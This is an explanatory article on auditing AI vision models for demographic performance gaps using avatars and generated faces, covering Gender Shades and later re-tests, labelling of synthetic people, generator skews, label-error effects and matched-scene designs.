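# Demographic balance audits of datasets built from avatars and synthetic people

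## What a demographic balance audit checks

A demographic balance audit tests whether an AI model performs about equally well on pictures of different groups of people. The auditor collects images or video clips and labels each one by the apparent gender, skin tone, ethnicity or age of the person depicted. Items with the same label, or the same combination of labels, form a subgroup. The auditor runs the model on every item and calculates a subgroup score, such as accuracy, for each subgroup. The gap is the highest subgroup score minus the lowest.

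Many recent test sets depict people who do not exist. Their makers fill them with avatars (digital figures they can reuse across scenes) or with faces from an image generator. They then split the dataset by apparent demographics, score a model on each part, and take similar scores as a sign of balance. Working out what the scores are evidence for is much harder than running this procedure.

Auditors split scores by group because an average can hide poor results for a small group. In an example from *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a system gets all 90 items from group A right and all 10 items from group B wrong, so it is 90% accurate overall but fails everyone in group B. Barocas, Guo and colleagues call the practice "disaggregated evaluation". They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with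 agreed roles, which covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. By that standard, most of what the AI literature calls audits cover only the testing stage.

### Gender Shades and its re-tests

Researchers were already splitting face-recognition results by race, gender and age in the early 2000s, but *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) set the pattern for later audits. It tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the subjects in IJB-A and 7.4% in Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the share of women in parliament and the spread of skin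 tones. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The resulting subgroups ranged from 21.3% of the set (darker-skinned women) to 30.3% (lighter-skinned men).

The error rates in April and May 2017 were:

| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
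|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who looked only at the last column would have seen products that were correct about 90% of the time. Darker-skinned women made up a fifth of the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

Image quality was another possible explanation for the higher error rates on darker-skinned faces. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so a classifier that did worse on poor images would have appeared to do worse on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore scored the 437 South African portraits separately, since these had consistent lighting and pose and included both lighter and darker faces. The three classifiers misclassified 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1% of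 the darker-skinned women in this subset and none of the lighter-skinned women. This is good evidence that image quality doesn't fully explain the disparity, although the subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also acknowledged that characteristics correlated with skin tone, such as face shape or gender presentation, might play a role. Barocas and colleagues note that other researchers later looked for possible causes using image-processing techniques and methods for explaining a model's outputs.

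All three companies soon responded by releasing new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested these on the same portraits in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had left out, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of those women.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) extended earlier audits to new faces and more tasks in October 2019. On photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 per subgroup, the gap between subgroups in gender classification was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon, and 19.10 for Clarifai, which no earlier study had audited. In age estimation, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the audited tasks. The age result needs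 some care because the celebrities' ages differed by subgroup. Lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and darker-skinned men 41.

The pattern has also persisted even though some of the original products are no longer available. *Face the Facts*, by Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, tested four systems between December 2022 and May 2023 on 1,492 faces of people who had stated their own race and gender. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.53% for Deepface to 98.39% for Amazon's Rekognition, and all four systems misclassified Black women at the highest rate. Deepface labelled only about one in five Black women as women. The study used new faces and labelled them by race instead of skin type, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2018.

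### The choices behind a score

Much of the argument over Gender Shades concerned decisions that Buolamwini and Gebru made before they tested any classifier. Barocas and colleagues list eleven such choices. Five concern the evaluation's setting: its goal, who runs it, whether it happens before or after release, whether it covers a whole system or one component, and whether it takes place in a laboratory or where people use the system. The other six are which groups to compare, which additional factors to account for and how, where the data comes from, which metric to use, how to analyse the scores, and how much to publish.

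An evaluation's goal affects how strict its design must be. A confirmatory evaluation tries to give conclusive evidence for or against a stated hypothesis, so it has to account for everything else that could affect the score. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible problems and can be much looser. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to design.

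These audits are hard mostly because of additional factors: lighting, pose, glasses, hairstyle and the camera. An auditor can let these vary as they do in real use, which is cheap but leaves in place any accidental correlation with the subgroups. Holding them constant removes the correlation but hides differences that appear only under other conditions. For example, poor light degrades face detection more for darker faces, which a test done only in good light would miss. The most informative design varies each factor over a range, in the same way for every subgroup. With real people, that means recruiting volunteers, photographing each of them under many conditions and paying them, which Barocas and colleagues describe as far more expensive than the alternatives.

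### Why makers use people who do not exist

In principle, an auditor can show a synthetic person in any lighting, as many times as needed, but how much control they have in practice depends on how that person was created.

A rendered avatar is a three-dimensional figure that graphics software draws into a scene. The auditor sets the light, the camera and the clothing, and can replace one figure with another in exactly the same place. Each figure counts as one identity, no matter how many clips it appears in.

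An image generator turns a description or other input into a picture. If the maker asks for an older woman in a kitchen, the generator fills in whatever the request leaves out, including what the kitchen looks like. Keeping the same face across several pictures requires extra techniques. *SynthFaces* (2026), a large collection of captioned synthetic people, uses a purpose-built sampler to control the demographics and groups its images by identity.

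To make an animated photograph, software combines a still portrait with a sound recording so that the face appears to speak. To test deepfake detectors, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *FairTalking-Bench* by pairing 2,964 portraits from a public collection of Flickr photographs with random clips of recorded talks. They ran each pair through eight generators, producing 23,712 fake videos. The person in such a video is usually someone who exists or once existed, and only the performance is invented.

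That difference affects privacy and consent, the reasons makers give most readily. Raji and colleagues point out that the people in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, which also came from Flickr, never agreed to be in a face-recognition dataset, whatever licence the photographer had chosen. They also found that balancing a test set puts more of this burden on minorities. Their source collection had so few Black celebrities that a photograph of one was twice as likely to end up in the test set as a photograph of a White celebrity. Animating a Flickr portrait does not solve the consent problem. Generated faces keep identifiable people out of the published test set, though the generators still learned from photographs of real people.

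Synthetic data is also used because some combinations of traits are rare in any collection of photographs, and some conditions appear faster than anyone can photograph them. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) gives the example of face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, which badly disrupted face recognition when little masked data was available. However, synthetic data can take a lot of computing to generate. The *FairTalking-Bench* videos took about 25,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

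### Three questions, one table of scores

Readers tend to use a table of subgroup scores to judge three different things: whether the dataset has an even composition, whether its material is harder for one subgroup, and whether the model treats the subgroups differently. Any combination of answers is possible.

A dataset has composition balance when its subgroups contain equal numbers of items or identities. An audit checks this by counting, without using the model's scores. Makers cannot assume that generated faces will be balanced. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that faces from all eight image generators it tested differed from the world's population in racial mix and leaned towards young adults, and that only two generators came close to an even gender split. Equal counts can also hide unequal variety. *SynthFaces* guarantees balanced labels, but some combinations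 may be less varied or less faithful where the underlying face generator saw few examples in training. *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of generated faces with and without expressions of pain, contains 5,355 nominally unique identities, but the faces in some subgroups resemble one another more than those in others.

Subgroups of equal size can still differ in difficulty. If one subgroup's clips are darker, blurrier or pose harder questions, its score will drop even if who appears in them has no effect on the model. Wu and colleagues used 48 subgroups of about equal size and trained detectors on balanced data too, but the accuracy of one detector still varied by 3.39 points over the eight combinations of gender and race. With the generator held fixed, accuracy was lowest for Black faces and highest for White faces in nearly all eight cases. The detectors may handle Black faces badly, or the generators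 may make more convincing fakes of them. Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in brightness or contrast across racial groups, but they compared only the real videos, after normalising the brightness and discarding the extremes.

To learn whether a model treats subgroups differently, an auditor has to compare its outputs when only the person changes. Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026), in *You Have a Face for Radio*, come close to this with speech recognition. They took 500 portraits, evenly split over five ethnicities and two genders, and lip-synced each to the same 150 recordings. A model that transcribes speech from video should produce the same transcript whoever appears to be speaking. The largest difference they found was in mWhisper-Flamingo, which made 4.05 more errors per hundred words on Indian-accented speech with Indian men's faces than with Asian American men's faces.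 Voice and wording cannot explain this difference, because the recordings were the same, but the lip-sync software may have animated some faces worse than others. Nachesa and colleagues repeated the test with motionless photographs and again found differences in some conditions, but the groups with the largest differences were not always the same, so this check only partly rules out the software as the cause.

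Small gaps can also be misread. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), four models identified the action in videos of people, and the standard deviation in accuracy across demographic groups was below 2.3 points. But the models answered "standing" for 65.6% to 88.3% of the clips. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will score about the same on every subgroup if the correct answers are distributed similarly across subgroups. There is also no agreed threshold for a small gap. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual deepfake benchmark, describes detector performance as "fairly balanced" in most cases. One detector scored 81.1 on White subjects and 74.7 on non-White subjects, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

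### An invented example: 480 clips

Suppose a team wants to know whether a vision-language model (one that takes images or video and text as input and responds in text) answers questions about clips equally well regardless of who appears in them. The team has 8 avatars, two for each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin, and makes 60 clips with each. The model answers one question per clip, and each answer is marked right or wrong.

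| Subgroup | Avatars | Clips | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 2 | 120 | 91 | 75.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 2 | 120 | 95 | 79.2% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 2 | 120 | 97 | 80.8% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 2 | 120 | 101 | 84.2% |
| All | 8 | 480 | 384 | 80.0% |

The gap is 8.3 points, although the composition is exactly even by both clips and avatars. The subgroups rank in the same order as they did for Microsoft's classifier in Gender Shades, from darker-skinned women at the bottom to lighter-skinned men at the top. This similarity could lead readers to treat the table as the same finding on a smaller scale.

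The resemblance is weak. Microsoft's result for darker-skinned women came from about 270 people, while the 75.8% here comes from only two avatars, so an odd haircut or a badly rendered mouth on either one could have affected it. The table also doesn't show whether all eight avatars appeared in the same scenes with the same questions. The gap is ten clips out of 120, which is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

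## Choosing subgroups and labelling people who do not exist

The team in the invented example sorted its eight avatars by gender and skin tone before scoring the model. Owens and colleagues used photographs of real people, so they could rely on the race and gender those people had stated. A synthetic person has no self-reported race or gender, so a label can record only what the maker intended or what viewers perceive.

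The perceived label usually matters more, because a model has access to the picture but not to the maker's intention. But perception depends on the viewer. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that researchers should first decide which aspect of gender a measurement needs. For bias in job interviews, that is the gender an interviewer would see, and for bias in CV screening it is the gender a name suggests. They add that the relevant perceiver is often the person who might discriminate. In an audit of a model, the relevant perceiver is the model itself. Auditors can't directly observe how it perceives a face, so they use human viewers as a proxy.

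Dong and Wang consider assigning gender from appearance illegitimate because it overrides people's authority over their own gender. In their view, labelling a generated face still reinforces a restrictive set of categories, even though it misgenders nobody. They accept such labels for measuring discrimination against people seen as women if no better method exists, but they don't think the labels can capture discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people.

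### Four sources of labels

The easiest label to get is the maker's own, taken from the wording of the prompt or the name of the avatar file. It is wrong whenever the figure doesn't look as the maker intended. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* checked eight image generators by prompting them for faces of a stated age, gender and race. Teenagers and adults aged 20 to 39 often looked the same, and two generators, Hunyuan and SD3, produced Indian faces that closely resembled Latino ones.

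Human raters directly record how they perceive a face, but they disagree with one another, and a single rater's judgments can shape a whole dataset. For *Capturing variability in children’s faces*, one researcher picked from 50,000 randomly generated faces until each of five perceived racial categories had 80 to 100 faces. The researcher expected some labels to be wrong and planned to have other raters check them.

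When a rater's label differs from the prompt, it can also be hard to tell which is wrong. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 raters labelled 300 generated faces. Their labels matched the prompt for 96% of Asian faces, 97% of Black faces and 89% of White faces, but they labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. The raters may have misread those faces, or the generators may not have followed the prompts.

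Automatic classifiers can label thousands of images cheaply. A common choice is FairFace, a neural network that estimates gender, race and age group. On photographs of real people, it was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age group 73%, and most of its age errors were in a neighbouring group. On generated faces, its gender labels matched the prompts almost perfectly, but it recognised only 70% of the faces that prompts had described as White and happy. A classifier may also have the bias that the auditor is looking for. In the test by Owens and colleagues, Deepface did so badly on Black women that an auditor who used it to form subgroups would put most of them among the men.

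Skin-tone scales avoid racial categories but have their own errors. The Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used, describes how skin reacts to sunlight, and a rendered avatar's skin has no such reaction. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, criticise the scale as skewed towards lighter skin and prefer the Monk scale, which has ten reference shades. A third measure, the Individual Typology Angle, is calculated from pixel colours. If L* is the lightness of the skin and b* its position between blue and yellow, the angle in degrees is arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π. Higher values mean lighter skin, but brighter lighting can change the result for the same person. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, show a face that their annotators placed in the darkest Fitzpatrick type but whose angle suggested the next lighter type, possibly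 because the picture was bright.

Maurya and colleagues also compared human and automatic raters on photographs of 19 people with known Monk ratings. Sixty volunteers put 59% of the images in the right band (light, medium or dark), while GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI vision-language model, put 81% in the right band. They then used GPT-5 mini to rate 2,515 generated portraits, though they acknowledge that it may rate generated faces less accurately than real photographs. The test used shades 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10 as its bands, but part of the audit divided faces into 1–5 and 6–10, so the 81% figure doesn't show how often the model puts faces in the wrong one of those two groups.

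### How VALID tested its avatars

*VALID* (Do, Zelenty and colleagues, 2023) describes a free library of avatars whose labels were checked with a large group of raters. The library has 42 base avatars, three for each combination of two genders and seven racial groups. The racial groups come from a US Census Bureau report. For each racial group and gender, the researchers averaged the facial features of several photographs, and an artist modelled avatars on the result. Twenty-two volunteers from the seven groups then asked for changes, such as a lower nose bridge or a more natural hair texture, until they approved the avatars.

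The next step was to test whether other people saw the avatars as their makers intended. The 132 raters came from 33 countries and included about 20 people from each racial group, except Pacific Islanders, who numbered 12. Each rater saw all 42 avatars from three angles, in the same grey shirt and lighting, and could choose more than one racial group for each. An avatar passed if most raters from its own group chose that group and did not choose another significantly more often. The table shows average agreement for the avatars that passed.

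| Avatars | Passed | Agreement, raters from other groups | Agreement, raters from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 of 6 | 97% | 99% |
| White | 6 of 6 | 95% | 94% |
| Asian | 6 of 6 | 94% | 97% |
| Hispanic | 6 of 6 | 55% | 75% |
| Native American | 4 of 6 | 58% | 75% |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 5 of 6 | 40% | 68% |
| Pacific Islander | 2 of 6 | 49% | 63% |

The last three rows look better than they should because they leave out the seven avatars that failed. Counting all six Native American avatars lowers agreement among Native American raters from 75% to 57%. Most raters recognised the intended gender of every avatar, though only 64% did for one avatar of a Native American woman.

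File names in the library follow the judgement of same-group raters. One avatar's file name labels him Hispanic because 80% of Hispanic raters saw him that way, although the full panel labelled him White. An auditor who relied on the file name would put him in a different subgroup than most viewers would.

These results also bear on the Middle Eastern faces that confused the 19 raters. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* concludes that people can't reliably label Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces by sight. VALID suggests that this depends partly on who the rater is, though even Middle Eastern raters often chose White as well.

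Do and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Most of the Pacific Islander raters were Māori, while the volunteers who had advised on those avatars were Samoan and Native Hawaiian. The two Native American avatars that failed were the only ones with short hair. If raters rely on long hair to recognise a group, a model may respond to it too, and an auditor could mistake an effect of hairstyle for an effect of race. Removing every avatar that raters find ambiguous would make the labels cleaner but limit the audit to avatars that look typical of their group.

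### Counting what a generator produces

When makers leave demographics out of their prompts, the generator determines who appears. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* measured the result with 56,000 faces, 1,000 from each of eight generators for each of seven prompts. The neutral prompt asked only for a photorealistic portrait of a person facing the front, and the other six added an emotion. FairFace labelled the faces.

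Under the neutral prompt, three generators produced mostly White faces, at rates of 80% or more, against about 11% of the world's population. In six of the eight, over 80% of faces appeared to be aged 20 to 39. The combinations were more uneven still, as the figures for Black women and girls under 40 show:

| Generator | Female | Black | Black, female and under 40 | Expected from the generator's own shares |
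|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 36.0% | 8.8% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SD3 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan | 82.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen | 12.7% | 20.1% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 9.3% |

The average share for Black female people under 40 was 1.3%, compared with the audit's benchmark of 5.27%. The audit calculated the benchmark by multiplying the world's shares of people under 40 (62.7%), female people (49.7%) and Black people (16.9%). This assumes that age and race are unrelated, which probably makes the benchmark too low because sub-Saharan Africa has a young population.

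The last column shows the same calculation based on each generator's own output. SD3 produced 6 such faces in 1,000, but its overall gender, race and age shares imply 23, so checking each attribute separately would have missed part of the shortfall. The evidence is weaker for FLUX (19 against an expected 25) and Qwen (17 against 21), because chance could easily explain differences that small.

Adding an emotion to the prompt changed the demographics of the generated faces. Averaged over the eight generators, the White share rose from 49.0% to 81.4% when the prompt asked for a disgusted person, and the Asian share fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. Asking for an angry person raised the share of faces aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. A team that used such prompts to test emotion recognition would get angry faces that were older than its happy ones, and could not tell whether a low score came from the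 anger or the age. The prompt's language can also affect the balance, as with Kolors, which made 46.2% of its faces female for English prompts but 0.3% for Chinese ones.

Dataset makers therefore need to count each condition separately after discarding unusable images. Software failed to find a face in 29.1% of Wan2.1's fearful images, often because hands covered the face, and the researchers replaced those images with new ones.

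### Testing composition with an imperfect classifier

If a classifier supplies the labels, some of an apparent imbalance may be classification error. Lafargue and colleagues designed a test that allows for this and tried it on 10,000 generated faces from a commercial collection and 1,500 celebrity photographs. Three people labelled every image by hand, and the researchers compared the automatic results with those labels. Their skin-type classifier was right for 76% of the generated faces and at most 65% of the celebrities.

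To test whether a dataset has the expected share of, say, women, the method works as follows:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images with hand-made labels.
2. Replace a random portion of the automatic labels, equal to the error rate, with labels drawn at random from the expected distribution.
3. Run three statistical tests of whether the shares match the expected ones.
4. Repeat the random replacement many times, take each test's median p-value (the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the shares were as expected), and go with the majority of the three tests.

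A second version tests whether two attributes, such as skin type and gender, are related. It randomly swaps some predicted gender labels and replaces some automatic skin-type labels with manual ones.

The correction makes it much easier for datasets to pass. In the first version, 20 of 135 results were consistent with the expected shares, compared with 6 without the correction. In the second, the correction changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them in the dataset's favour. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the second version is lenient, and say they would rather encourage people to use the tool than catch every imbalance.

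The test is lenient because step 2 mixes in labels from the distribution that the auditor is testing for. Suppose 60% of the faces are women and the classifier mislabels 10% of each gender. It will label 58% of the faces as women. Replacing a tenth of the labels with an even split lowers this to 57.2%, further from the true 60%. An auditor would have to adjust in the opposite direction to recover the true figure, by calculating (58 − 10) / 0.8 = 60. The method is more useful when a classifier errs mainly in one direction, since such errors can make a balanced dataset look unbalanced. A dataset that fails this test is probably unbalanced, but a pass is weak evidence of balance.

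The generated collection's maker had aimed for almost equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic faces, but the collection still failed the balance audit for gender and for nearly all age bands and skin types. Women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Wrong labels also distort the gap between subgroup scores. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly for group A and 75% for group B, with 240 clips in each. If 10% of each group's clips are labelled as the other group, the clips labelled A include 216 from A and 24 from B. The model's accuracy is then 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 75 = 84% on clips labelled A and 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 85 = 76% on clips labelled B. The measured gap is 8 points, while the true gap is 10.

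Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give the general rule:

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

Here α is the share of clips labelled A that belong to B, and β is the share labelled B that belong to A. For synthetic people, a clip "belongs" to the subgroup that the auditor meant to measure, such as the one that most raters on a panel chose.

*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the effect of label errors depends on group size. The formula implies that it does. If group A has 900 clips and group B has 100, mislabelling 10% of each moves 90 clips into B and only 10 out. Half of the clips labelled B then come from A, and a true gap of 10 points is measured as 4.9.

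The rule applies only when labelling errors are unrelated to the model's scores, an assumption that *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) also points out. Poor lighting could easily violate this assumption by making a face harder to label and a question harder to answer. Suppose the model is 80% accurate on both group A and group B, which have 240 clips each, but 24 dimly lit clips from A are labelled B, and the model gets only 12 of those right. Measured accuracy is then 180 out of 216 (83.3%) for A and 204 out of 264 (77.3%) for B, a gap of 6 points even though the true accuracies are equal.

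With avatars, errors come in larger blocks. In the invented example, one wrong label would move half of a subgroup's clips.

### Choosing the categories

Two genders, four racial groups and six age bands make 48 combinations, or cells, the same number as in the deepfake benchmark by Wu and colleagues. If the invented example's 480 clips were spread evenly over these cells, each would have ten, enough to show only a very large gap. The example's eight avatars could fill at most eight cells.

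Auditors often limit the number of subgroups by leaving out an attribute. According to *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of audits of image generators, automated audits that combine attributes usually cover only gender and race. This omits age, although seven of the eight rarest combinations in the audit of eight generators were of people aged 60 or over. Nearly all these audits also leave out anyone who doesn't appear to be a man or a woman.

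Merging categories loses information too. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* put Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into a single group called "Others" because FairFace often confused them. The labels became more reliable, but the audit could no longer detect a shortage of any one of these groups. In an audit of scores, merging three subgroups of equal size with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% would give 80% and hide the 20-point gap between the best and worst.

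The position of a boundary also affects how reliably people can label skin type. Lafargue and colleagues merged Fitzpatrick types III and IV because their non-expert annotators rarely agreed on which was which. Buolamwini and Gebru divided lighter from darker skin between these same two types, but a dermatologist assigned their labels. A team that copies their two categories but uses untrained raters should expect many errors near the boundary.

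Some categories, such as country of origin, are available only for real people and not for synthetic ones. The US standards agency NIST groups faces by country of origin in its face-recognition tests, as *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* notes, and so avoids assigning race by sight.

The suspected cause of a gap is the best guide to which categories to keep. If a team thinks the model struggles with dark faces in dim rooms, it needs skin tone more than race. If it suspects that the model associates certain faces with certain jobs, perceived race and gender matter more. Recording detailed labels and merging them only for reporting is safest, because splitting a merged category later requires labelling the people again. Covering all 48 cells with two avatars each and 60 clips per avatar would take 96 avatars and 5,760 clips. The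 team in the example has eight avatars, so it uses only gender and skin tone and cannot draw conclusions about age.

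## Showing different people in the same scene

After defining its subgroups, the team in the invented example has to choose scenes for its avatars. It could film 60 different scenes for each avatar, or write 60 scenes and use all eight avatars in each one. Both plans produce 480 clips and subgroups of equal size. The second plan, a matched-scenes design, supports a stronger conclusion because only the person changes from one subgroup to the next.

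Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly in bright scenes and 60% in dim ones, no matter who appears. If a third of the shared scenes are dim, every subgroup scores 80%. Now suppose each avatar has its own scenes, and by accident 25 of the 60 are dim for each darker-skinned woman but only 15 for each lighter-skinned man. The women's clips score 77.5% and the men's 82.5%, a gap of 5 points that has nothing to do with the people. Put simply:

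measured gap = effect of the person + difference in scene difficulty

Matching makes the second term zero, even for sources of difficulty that nobody thought to measure. It also lets the team compare the model's eight answers to the same question in the same scene, so it can use paired statistical tests.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) distinguishes observation from experiment. An auditor who collects photographs can conclude that a system's accuracy differs between the women and the men in that collection. To conclude that gender affects accuracy, the auditor has to change only the apparent gender.

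Matching has two limits: the result covers only the conditions that the scenes include, and the people themselves remain unmatched.

### Swapping a rendered avatar

Graphics software gives an auditor the most direct control over a scene. *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* (2018) is an early example, though it describes a search for failures rather than a strictly matched comparison. The researchers placed one head-and-torso figure in a simulated room with windows, overhead lights and spotlights. They varied the figure's skin type, its wrinkles, the tilt and sideways turn of its head, and how far its mouth and eyes were open. They sent the pictures to face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++. Every picture contained a head, so the researchers counted a miss whenever a detector found no face.

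Six continuous settings allow too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers used Bayesian optimisation. After each picture, a statistical model updates its estimate of how likely a miss is at every combination of settings. The next picture uses a combination where a miss looks likely or where the estimate is still uncertain. After 800 pictures, this search had found 724 misses, compared with 503 for settings chosen at random. The missed faces tended to have darker skin and, to a lesser extent, more wrinkles. The skew was smallest for IBM's detector, probably because the company had improved it after Gender Shades.

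The skew is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because after 1,000 pictures it was visible in the guided search but not in the random one. The random search varies skin type independently of head position, while the guided search keeps trying settings close to those of earlier misses. If the first few missed faces happen to have dark skin, the guided search may go on to try dark-skinned faces in extreme poses that a detector would miss whatever the skin type. Some heads were turned by up to 145 degrees, almost directly away from the camera. Rendering each missed picture again with several skin types, while keeping the other five settings the same, could settle whether skin type caused the misses.

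*Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* extends the search by replacing the renderer with a face generator, and *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (2022) uses a simulator to look for faces that recognition systems get wrong. These methods are good at finding failures, but because they look for them deliberately, the share of pictures that fail isn't an error rate. An auditor therefore can't subtract one group's share from another's to get the gap in error rates.

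The team in the example needs a simpler procedure. The team builds a room, fixes the camera and lights, and records a performance as skeletal movements. The software applies those movements to the first avatar and renders the clip. The team then swaps in another avatar, changes nothing else, and renders again.

Changing the avatar may also change other parts of the image. Clothes usually come with the figure, and a shirt that fits one body may need a different cut or pattern on another. If the question is "What is she holding?", a loose sleeve that covers the object matters more than the face. Body size affects where the figure appears in the picture, so a taller avatar's head may leave the frame. A hand that closes around a cup on one skeleton may pass through it on another. Hair can hide an expression or cast a shadow across it.

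Changing the avatar can also change the exposure of the whole picture, which is easy to overlook because it happens in the camera. Suppose the figure fills 30% of the frame and the room reflects 20% of the light that falls on it. If lighter skin reflects 40% and darker skin 10%, the average reflectance of the picture is 26% with one avatar and 17% with the other. A simulated camera with automatic exposure would brighten the second picture, including the room, by a factor of about 1.5. The team can lock the exposure, which keeps the room identical but may leave less visible detail in darker faces. Locking the exposure isolates the effect of the person, while automatic exposure is closer to what users would get, because real phones adjust automatically. Rendering both versions takes only more computing time.

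### Editing a face generator's internal code

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. Similar codes produce similar faces, so an editor can change a face gradually by moving its code in a chosen direction. Liang and colleagues used this to match the people as well as the conditions. They were testing face recognition, where a system must decide whether two pictures show the same person. Their method has seven steps:

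1. Generate "seed" faces from random codes. From 1,000 seeds, a human annotator chose 300 that looked realistic and could be edited as intended, and an algorithm cut these to the 100 with the most varied face shapes.
2. Turn each seed into six faces, one for each combination of two genders and three races (White, Black and East Asian). This gave 600 identities.
3. Vary the pose, lighting, age and expression of each identity in the same way, for a total of 10,200 images.
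4. Pair the images. Each identity's starting image went into pairs with its own variations (12,000 pairs) and with variations of three other identities of the same race and gender (36,000 pairs).
5. Ask nine people per pair whether the two faces belong to the same person.
6. Ask nine people per image about its apparent age, gender, skin type and expression, and how fake it looks.
7. Run the face recognition models on the pairs and compare their decisions with the human consensus.

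Steps 5 and 6 took 555,000 human annotations, which were necessary because nobody can look up whether two generated faces are the same person. For each pair, Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest of the nine scores and averaged the rest.

To find the editing directions for step 2, they generated 100,000 faces and labelled them with a public classifier. They then calculated the boundary that best separated, for example, the codes of faces labelled male from the codes of faces labelled female. Moving a code straight across this boundary changes the face's apparent gender. All six faces come from one seed, so they should share most of their other features.

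The three models tested, all built for research, made the fewest errors on White men and women. When the pose changed between the two pictures, one model did much worse on Black women than on any other group. When the age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting affected the groups fairly evenly, although one model had more trouble with Black and East Asian women. Differences between men and women were less consistent than those between races.

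A generator trained on few Black faces might draw them too much alike. They would then be harder to tell apart, and the resulting errors could be mistaken for a fault in the recognition model. Human annotators found pairs from every group about equally easy to judge, which is evidence against this explanation. However, the annotators may not have come from varied parts of the world, and people tend to recognise faces from their own group more accurately.

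The larger weakness is in the editing directions. If most of the faces the classifier labelled female also have long hair, editing a face along the gender direction will lengthen its hair too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that edits can change unintended features, a problem that also affected a 2020 experiment on gender classification. Hair, at least, doesn't seem to explain their results, since they found similar trends when they repeated the test with the hair removed.

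### Checking edits without people

Half a million annotations are expensive, and each new attribute needs more of them. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, replaced most of this work with automated checks. Their dataset contains pairs of images of one generated person with and without a feature such as sunglasses, a beard or a darker skin tone. It covers 20 features and eight demographic groups. A pair has to meet three requirements:

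- Validity: the edited face has no unnatural distortions and still looks like the same person.
- Correctness: the intended feature really did change.
- Specificity: no other feature on the list changed, apart from closely related ones.

One set of detectors checks for distortions. Vision-language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google check the features, and for each combination of feature and group, Ramesh and colleagues used the model that agreed best with human labels. They left out an automatic check that the two images show the same person because it would need a face recognition system, which would bias the dataset towards faces that such systems already handle well. Instead, they adjusted the editing software by hand, and in a later survey most respondents agreed that the person was the same in 95% of pairs.

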